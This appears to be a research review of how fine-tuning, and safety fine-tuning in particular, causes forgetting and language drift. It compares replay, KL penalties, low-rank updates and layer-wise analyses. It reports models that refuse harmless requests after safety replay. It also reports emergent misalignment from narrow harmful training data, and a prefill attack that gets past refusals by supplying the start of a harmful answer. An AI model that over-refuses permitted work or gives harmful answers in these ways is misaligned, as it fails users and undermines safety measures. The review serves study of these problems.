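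Two checks support the explanation about brief study. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's, so imitation did filter out some oddities. When the researchers stopped the cycles and continued ordinary task training, the English score fell sharply while the task score kept rising. But a teacher that trains for too long drifts before the student copies it, and a student can learn a consistent bad habit as easily as a good one.

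The researchers also tried a KL penalty, but it left the agents worse at both English and the task than no protection at all. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards variety, since removing it helped. This was not a fair test of today's KL penalties, because the comparison model was trained only on English photo captions and did not receive the French sentence. The usual reference model is a frozen copy of the model being trained and receives the same input.

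### When the old data and the new task conflict

The table shows each method at its best German score, so it doesn't show a problem with supervised self-play. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) trained the agents for longer and found that their English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, even though they were still practising on human data. Giving that data more weight only delayed the collapse, and it also lowered the task score.

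Lu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which each kind of training pushes the model's weights. Early on, the gradients from the game and the human data were unrelated. Around the time of the collapse, they began to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the human data came from TED talks and the game used photo captions, and the two have different vocabularies. They did not establish how the conflict damaged the language.

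Seeded iterated learning had the opposite weakness. Its agents wrote good English but gave lower probabilities to translations written by people. The researchers therefore trained the teacher on human data while it played the game, and trained the student only to imitate the teacher. This combination avoided the collapse and gave the highest English score, but was still somewhat worse than supervised self-play at predicting human translations. Mixing human data directly into the student's training data worked less well and was very sensitive to the proportions.

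In safety fine-tuning, replay data may fail to protect the model even when it is good English. If it differs a lot from the new examples, it may interfere with learning them.

### Text the model writes itself

Developers seldom publish the data they trained a model on, so outsiders cannot replay it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let a frozen copy of the model write the replay data instead. The training loss is

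L = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where λ sets the strength of the replay. If π₀ is the frozen copy, π the model in training and x a text written by π₀, then

KL(π₀‖π) = E[ ln π₀(x) ] − E[ ln π(x) ].

Training cannot change the first term, so ordinary next-token training on the copy's own text minimises KL(π₀‖π) on average. This makes it a kind of KL penalty, but in the opposite direction from the usual one, KL(π‖π₀), so it resists the loss of ordinary text.

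Marek and colleagues compared this plain training with a version that calculates the KL divergence at every token. Plain training treats the token the copy sampled as the only right answer. The KL version uses the copy's probabilities for all next tokens, so it gives a less noisy signal.

In their main comparison, they took a 205-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Fine-tuning without protection taught it the new material but made it worse at predicting the old. Low-rank updates taught it less and made it forget more. Replay with a KL loss led to the least forgetting, and replay with plain next-token training led to only slightly more. For the KL version, text the model wrote itself worked as well as the real training data.

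The gap between the two kinds of replay was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a finished chat model. The researchers trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. It produced text like its original training data, such as an article about Cinderella or the start of a Python program. They also tried the public training data of another model, OLMo 3, as a substitute.

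KL replay on either set of texts almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on the OLMo data, which worked well with KL, made forgetting worse than no replay. The researchers suggest that imitating this data taught the model another new distribution, while KL replay only trained it to keep its old predictions.

Replay also works less well when a model has no spare capacity, regardless of the choice of data. A 6-million-parameter model trained on an ordinary amount of text learned Spanish without losing English. After training on about 850 times as much text, a model of the same size had no spare capacity, and every gain in Spanish came with some loss of English. A thousand short refusals contain little new information, so this limit probably matters less for narrow safety fine-tuning than for learning a language.

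None of these experiments involved safety training, and the tests for the chat model measured knowledge rather than wording. Text that starts from an empty document may also contain little evidence of how the model talks to users or reasons through a problem.

### Replay and a KL penalty together

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 combinations of replay and KL penalty on four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned one of five harmless tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, from 1,000 examples using low-rank updates. Replay consisted of next-token training on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The paper calls this approximate replay because Qwen's own training data is not public.

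The first number in each cell is forgetting, the average drop in points on six general benchmarks. The second is new learning, the average gain in similarity to the correct answers on the new task. Both are averages over the four models.

| Replay examples per new example | No KL penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
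| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | −0.1 / 1.7 | −0.1 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

(For three replay examples and no penalty, the published average for new learning is 2.7, but the figures for the four models average 2.5.)

Without protection, the models forgot a great deal after very little training. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the smallest model's starting score. Low-rank updates did not prevent forgetting here, although the trained weights amounted to less than 0.5% of each model.

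Replay alone cut forgetting by about two thirds and hardly affected new learning. A KL penalty of 0.01 cut forgetting by more than nine tenths, but the models then learned about a quarter less. A penalty of 0.1 stopped the forgetting but also prevented most of the new learning. The best balance came from combining a weak penalty of 0.001 with three replay examples for each new one. This reduced forgetting from 15.4 to 2.0 points, and the models learned at least as much as they did without protection.

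One replay example per new example gave most of the benefit, and going from three to seven brought no further gain. Each added replay example also slows training, with one per new example roughly doubling the computation, whereas a KL penalty adds little computation when the updates are low-rank.

Riemer and colleagues disagree with Marek and colleagues on two points. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had written itself, but it was not varied enough to help much. They found next-token training on substitute web data useful, while Marek and colleagues found it harmful for Llama. The experiments differ in model, amount of new training and replay corpus, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement. Until someone runs both recipes on one model, it is safer to test a replay set on the model in question than to assume that self-written or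 public text always works.

### Protecting safety while a model learns something else

The next comparisons all test the reverse of safety fine-tuning. In each, a model that already behaves safely is trained on something else, then tested to see whether it still behaves safely. These comparisons can show how strongly each method resists change, but not whether it protects language or reasoning when a model is trained on safety data.

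Some of them concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. A good defence would keep the harm from spreading but still let the model learn the narrow task. The researchers compared:

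- a KL penalty, calculated on the harmful training examples themselves
- a preservation loss on the model's internal representations
- persona vectors, which push the network's activations in an "evil" direction during training so that the weights have less reason to move that way
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- interleaving, which adds 5% ordinary chat data.

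They also tried two other forms of interleaving. In one, the original model wrote the answers to the chat prompts. In the other, the researchers selected the most useful examples. They had several deliberately misaligned models and the aligned model predict each answer, and gave the example the score

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L is the average loss per token and ε is a small constant. A high score means that the misaligned models find the answer much less natural than the aligned model does. The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, and these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

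The table gives averages over the four subjects, calculated from the published figures. A larger number in the last column means the model learned more of its narrow task, although the task itself is bad.

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
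| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preservation loss | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Chat data with the model's own answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected chat data, no refusals | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected chat data, which removed about 95% of the general harm without slowing the narrow learning. But the KL penalty might be a better choice for limiting language drift. With the penalty, the model stayed almost as coherent as it was before training, while with the selected chat data it gave incoherent answers ten times as often. This is partly because the penalised model changed less overall, as its weaker learning shows. The coherence scores also come from an automatic judge and single training runs.

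When the selected data included refusals, 17.0% of the general answers were incoherent, compared with 13.4% after filtering. The difference is modest, but it is a rare sign that refusals in the training data can make answers to ordinary questions worse.

In another test, the researchers taught the model algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Without protection, the model learned to solve 30% to 38% of the problems with the new meanings, but with the KL penalty it solved at most 1%. Interleaving did not hinder learning. The KL penalty can therefore block changes in meaning that a developer intends, as well as accidental ones. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalised model did slightly better than the unprotected one (45% against 42%), so the severe loss seen in the algebra test may be unusual.

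The researchers also used a reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% before training to 90.7% without protection, 87.7% with a KL penalty and 93.7% with 20% chat data. Persona vectors did badly, and at the higher strength accuracy fell to 38.3%.

A KL penalty looks better than replay when both use the same separate examples. Another study trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour to protect it. Of the seven methods compared, a KL penalty calculated on those examples gave the best balance between learning the task and staying safe elsewhere. Mixing the same examples into the training data did not prevent harmful behaviour elsewhere, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model learn less of the task. The model had not written the answers in those examples,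 so with replay it could learn to imitate a few hundred answers and still change everywhere else, whereas the penalty kept it close to its original way of responding.

The choice of prompts helps explain why the two results differ. Kaczér and colleagues calculated their penalty on the examples the model was supposed to learn from, while the other group used separate examples. Marek and colleagues also used separate examples, calculating KL on replayed text.

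The content of the replayed examples also matters. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment. Mixing in the model's reports about itself reduced the misalignment more than ordinary instructions or inoculation prompting did. However, at the highest dose, the reports added 50% more training examples, while inoculation prompting adds none.

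### Imitating refusals or matching the old model

Replay can preserve safety by training the model to imitate good answers to the replayed prompts, or to match the original model's predictions on them. The two are easy to confuse, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated them in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples of each.

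Each time, they mixed in the same 500 replay examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. With task loss L_task, the full loss was

L = L_task + β · L_imitate + α · L_match.

L_imitate is the ordinary SFT loss on the supplied answers. L_match is the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for every possible next token. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives the four versions in the table. The harmful column shows how often the final model complied with harmful requests. The other two columns show how often it refused harmless requests in XSTest and in the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard. Each figure is an average over three orders of the tasks.

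| Model | Replay | Harmful | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | None | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | Imitate | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | Match | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Before training | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | None | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
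| Llama | Imitate | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Match | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Matching kept both models close to their starting points, so it also preserved their faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. This kind of replay, like a KL penalty, is limited by the quality of the model it copies.

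Imitation made both models much safer than they had been at the start, but it also made them refuse far more harmless requests. Scores on the new tasks did not fall. On Mistral, for instance, the average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every version. A developer who checked only task scores and responses to harmful requests would have missed the increase in refusals of harmless ones.

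Calling the imitation version "preservation" is misleading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the original model already refused, but they trained on refusals from a public dataset instead of the model's own. Mistral then became far more likely to refuse everything else. In effect, its training included a small amount of narrow safety fine-tuning, and the 150 harmless examples did not prevent the over-refusal.

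That makes this version the closest match here to the case at issue, although the study as a whole tests the reverse. Adding the matching loss cut XSTest refusals from 28.0% to 17.3% for Mistral and from 24.9% to 10.5% for Llama, but over-refusal barely fell on the harder test. Harmful compliance rose by 6 points for Mistral and almost not at all for Llama.

The mix of examples also mattered. The researchers tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for Mistral, with both losses, in two of the task orders. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6.

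### Replay during safety training

Some safety datasets already include a little harmless data. The 100 harmless requests in R1-ACT may have reduced over-refusal in Xie and colleagues' model, but its reasoning accuracy still fell. A hundred helpful answers may teach a model when not to refuse while giving it no practice at long mathematical reasoning.

Developers would probably have to replay that reasoning to protect it. They could give the original model mathematics problems, keep its full chains of thought, and calculate KL(π₀‖π) on them while training the model to refuse. Text generated from an empty document is unlikely to contain many such chains. *ThinkSafe* uses a related method, but the model writes both the safety examples and the replay, so both change at once.

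A clean test would use the same 1,000 DirectRefusal examples in every run. The first run would add self-written chains as plain training data, the second would use the same chains to compute a KL penalty, and the third would compute the penalty on the refusals instead. The researchers would need to compare the models at equal levels of safety, because a method that stops the model from learning to refuse would otherwise seem to protect everything else. They would also need to read the mathematics answers, since none of the replay studies in language models measured whether words kept their usual meanings.

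## Where in the model and its text does the drift occur?

Safety training often changes the first few words of an answer more than the rest, and most kinds of fine-tuning change the later layers more than the earlier ones. These findings cover change in general, not language drift specifically. Most of the measurements use harmful requests, where the model is supposed to change, and few use ordinary text, where drift would do harm.

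### The first words of an answer

The best-known result about location comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. The paper measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at each token position in harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

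Safety training had mostly taught the chat models how to begin their replies. Llama-2's chat version opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x explains why so little change is enough. If h₁ is the first token of the answer, then

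π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this to almost zero by changing only the first factor. SFT examples rarely show a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In reward training, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the text that the second factor covers. A KL penalty favours the same shortcut, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token.

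The shortcut leaves a model vulnerable when a harmful answer has already been started. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version completed it harmfully 42% of the time. They then trained the model on 256 examples, many of which switched to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, along with the model's own earlier answers to harmless instructions. The rate fell to 3%, while the model's win rate in a general test of answer quality fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The depth of the change therefore depends on the training examples.

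### Newer tests of depth

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. The paper also lists the tokens to which the original model gave a higher probability than the trained one did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and they also appeared in answers to harmless instructions. This hints at a change in style, but safety training may not be the cause, because a chat model also learns to format its answers as an assistant, and the two models in this token comparison came from different Llama releases.

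Fu and colleagues gave a frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B a safety instruction and compared its predictions with those of a copy without the instruction. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens, faded after about 30, and was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here". The early tokens therefore seem to determine whether the model complies or refuses. SFT gives every token in an example the same weight, and Fu and colleagues suspect that training on all the other tokens disturbs reasoning without adding much safety.

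With other kinds of training, the change appears elsewhere in the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding what to do. The change was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO.

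Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also measured drift on ordinary text in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to assess harmful requests, then compared the models' predictions before and after training. The KL divergence stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. Safety training can therefore change predictions throughout a model's answers to harmful requests without changing much else.

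However, their method was designed to have this effect. It mixes in reasoning problems and applies a small KL penalty. It also compares the gradient for safety, g_s, with the gradient for reasoning, g_r. When the two conflict, it replaces the safety gradient with

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r,

which removes the part that would make reasoning worse. The result does not reveal what happens under DirectRefusal, which has no such protection. Measuring the divergence at each token of a mathematics answer after DirectRefusal training would fill this gap.

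### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and its original version, and compared the activations at the first five tokens.

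The average difference revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its training data. When they removed it, the model got better at predicting unrelated text and worse at predicting its training data, so the shift caused some of the harm.

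The researchers suspect that the shift comes from overfitting to training examples that all share one subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift, though it sometimes weakened the intended learning. A dataset of refusals also has one subject, so it might cause a similar shift, but none of the 33 models had learned to refuse.

### Activations and features

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own contribution to the activations it receives. Activations are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates them into a much longer list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as bullet points or the wording of refusals. In simplified form,

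z = f( (h − b)W + c ),

where h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and b, W and c are fixed after the autoencoder's own training. The function f sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Chopra (2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*) used this tool on Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model with 26 layers. Chopra trained separate copies to refuse harmful requests, solve mathematics problems, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or call software tools, then compared each copy with the original on 100 new examples of its task. The table gives the cosine similarity after 2,000 training examples, where 1 means no change in direction. It leaves out tool calling, which had only 50 training examples.

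| Training | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Safety | Features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Mathematics | Activations | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| Mathematics | Features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Sentence logic | Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Sentence logic | Features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The activations hardly seem to change, but the features change a lot. A simplified example shows how both can be true. The lists (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the large first number dominates. An autoencoder first subtracts a fixed list b. If b is (10, 0, 0), this leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. A high similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that a model still represents text as it did before.

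The feature scores may exaggerate the change, though. The autoencoder was trained on the original model's activations, so it may describe the fine-tuned model's activations less accurately. A tiny change in activation can also switch a feature on or off if it crosses the feature's threshold.

### Does safety training affect early layers more?

By Chopra's direct measure, safety training changed layer 22 the most, and by almost exactly as much as mathematics training did. Greater change in later layers seems to be common in SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary instruction training in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, a measure of similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

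A difference seen in a late layer can originate in an earlier one, because each layer adds to what it receives. A change made at layer 7, for example, can carry through to layer 22, and other changes can build on it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the weights, which had changed most in the top layers too.

Chopra nevertheless argues, using a different measurement, that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers more than later ones. Chopra found the main directions in which each layer's activations had changed, pushed the original activations slightly along each direction, and counted how many features switched on or off. Some directions switched unusually many features for their layer. Safety training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, compared with one and two for mathematics, one and one for sentence logic, and one and five for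 tool calling.

Chopra also reports 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction, so these figures only restate that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. The number of directions does not measure how much a layer changed. A difference of three to one in a single small model is weak evidence that safety training works differently from other training.

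The kinds of features may matter more for language drift. An automatic judge sorted the features by their descriptions. Of the 30 at layer 7, only two concerned safety, six concerned reasoning, and six seemed unrelated to any training goal. Of the 10 at layer 22, none concerned safety and four concerned reasoning. Safety training thus seems to change features that don't concern safety. However, the test examples for this copy were all harmful requests, so the experiment cannot show whether the same features change when the model solves an equation.

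A layer number found in one model may not apply to another. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which training on reasoning weakens safety. The layers that changed more on harmful requests than on harmless ones were layers 20 to 26 in a 3-billion-parameter model but layers 15 to 19 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Small updates to the weights

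Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A low-rank update keeps the original weight matrix W and adds a restricted change to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the change. With r = 1, the update looks for a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to its output. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, training then adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

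Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether such a small update can teach refusal. They trained two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning made both models safe but reduced their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. With rank-1 updates, the best versions of the smaller model were slightly less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones but reasoned better than the original model on every test. The larger model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and lost little accuracy.

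In the 14-billion-parameter model, changing only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than changing an early or late block of the same size. This is consistent with the finding that SFT changes late layers most, because the layers that change most when training is unrestricted need not be the best ones to train.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that full fine-tuning may interfere with reasoning by making changes that refusal does not require. By their account, refusal needs a change in only a few directions, but full fine-tuning changed most layers of the larger model in roughly 40 to 100. Their other evidence for this is mixed. Low-rank updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full updates did, but reducing the overlap further gave only small and inconsistent gains. They also used the same learning rate for both kinds of training,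 which does not make the changes equally large, so full fine-tuning may have done more damage partly because it moved the weights further.

Full fine-tuning does not always damage reasoning. Fu and colleagues updated every weight, with a learning rate one fifth as high, and trained each model on its own current outputs. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 3.7 points in the smallest of their five models and changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points in the other four. Low-rank updates are not always harmless either. Riemer and colleagues saw severe forgetting with them on ordinary tasks.

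The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared the update from their harmless fine-tuning with random updates of the same size in every part of the model. The real update raised the share of Korean replies flagged as harmful by 14.1 points, while the random ones moved it by 0.3 points in either direction. This is again the reverse case, but it is a reason for caution about explanations based only on how far the weights moved, such as the one Yousaf and colleagues suggested for SafeR-CLIP.

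Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for over-refusal. In *ThinkSafe*, over-refusal rose sharply in Qwen3-8B after low-rank training on DirectRefusal. A low-rank update may protect reasoning while still teaching the model to refuse too much.

### From remedy to location

Remedies for the drift may also show where it occurs. If holding one part of a model in place prevents some damage, perhaps the damage began there. The table applies this reasoning to five methods.

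| Method | What it protected or restored | What stayed damaged or untested | Location this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in the picture game | Most of the fluency | People understood the speaker less well than before training | The speaker's choice of words |
| Frozen captioner with a reranker | Grammar and success with people | A reranker could still shift the meaning of a word | The weights that write sentences |
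| Preservation of neighbours in an image generator | Nearly all the lost detail | Some detail in a newer generator | Relations between representations |
| Replay of the model's own text with a KL loss | General knowledge | Wording was not measured | Text missing from the new data |
| Low-rank updates | Most of the reasoning accuracy | Over-refusal | Unneeded directions in the weights |

The last column depends on the reasoning behind it, which DirectRefusal lets us test. Xie and colleagues prevented most of the loss in a 7-billion-parameter model by having it reword the examples. Xue and Mirzasoleiman avoided the loss in a model of similar size by restricting the weight update without changing the examples. By the table's reasoning, the damage began in the wording in the first case and in the weights in the second.

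More likely, both remedies interrupt the same chain of causes. The examples determine the gradients, the gradients change the weights, the weights change the representations, and the representations change what the model writes. An intervention at any of these points can reduce the damage to the output. In the translation game, for example, the cause was a reward that ignored wording, but Lee and colleagues restored the grammar by scoring the finished messages.

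A remedy can also work where nothing was damaged. Starting a reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" made the original Llama-2 much safer, although that model had never had safety training. A failed remedy is equally hard to interpret, because a preservation loss may act on the right layers but be too weak or cover the wrong examples.

Swapping layers between the original and safety-trained models would give stronger evidence. Researchers could restore the original weights in one block of the safety-trained model's layers and see whether its mathematics answers recover. They could then put the trained block into the original model and see whether its answers get worse. If both happened, that block would account for much of the damage, though the swap would not show which part of the training caused it.

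The same idea works for text, where the original model could write the first ten tokens of a solution and the safety-trained model could continue. One programming test already did something similar by accident. It began every answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushed models straight into writing code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it gave an unfair advantage to their fully fine-tuned model, which otherwise often refused programming problems. They suspect the sentence also explains why an earlier study found high accuracy in a model trained this way. If they are right, the model still had some of the programming ability it seemed to have lost, but didn't show it when it began its answers with a refusal.
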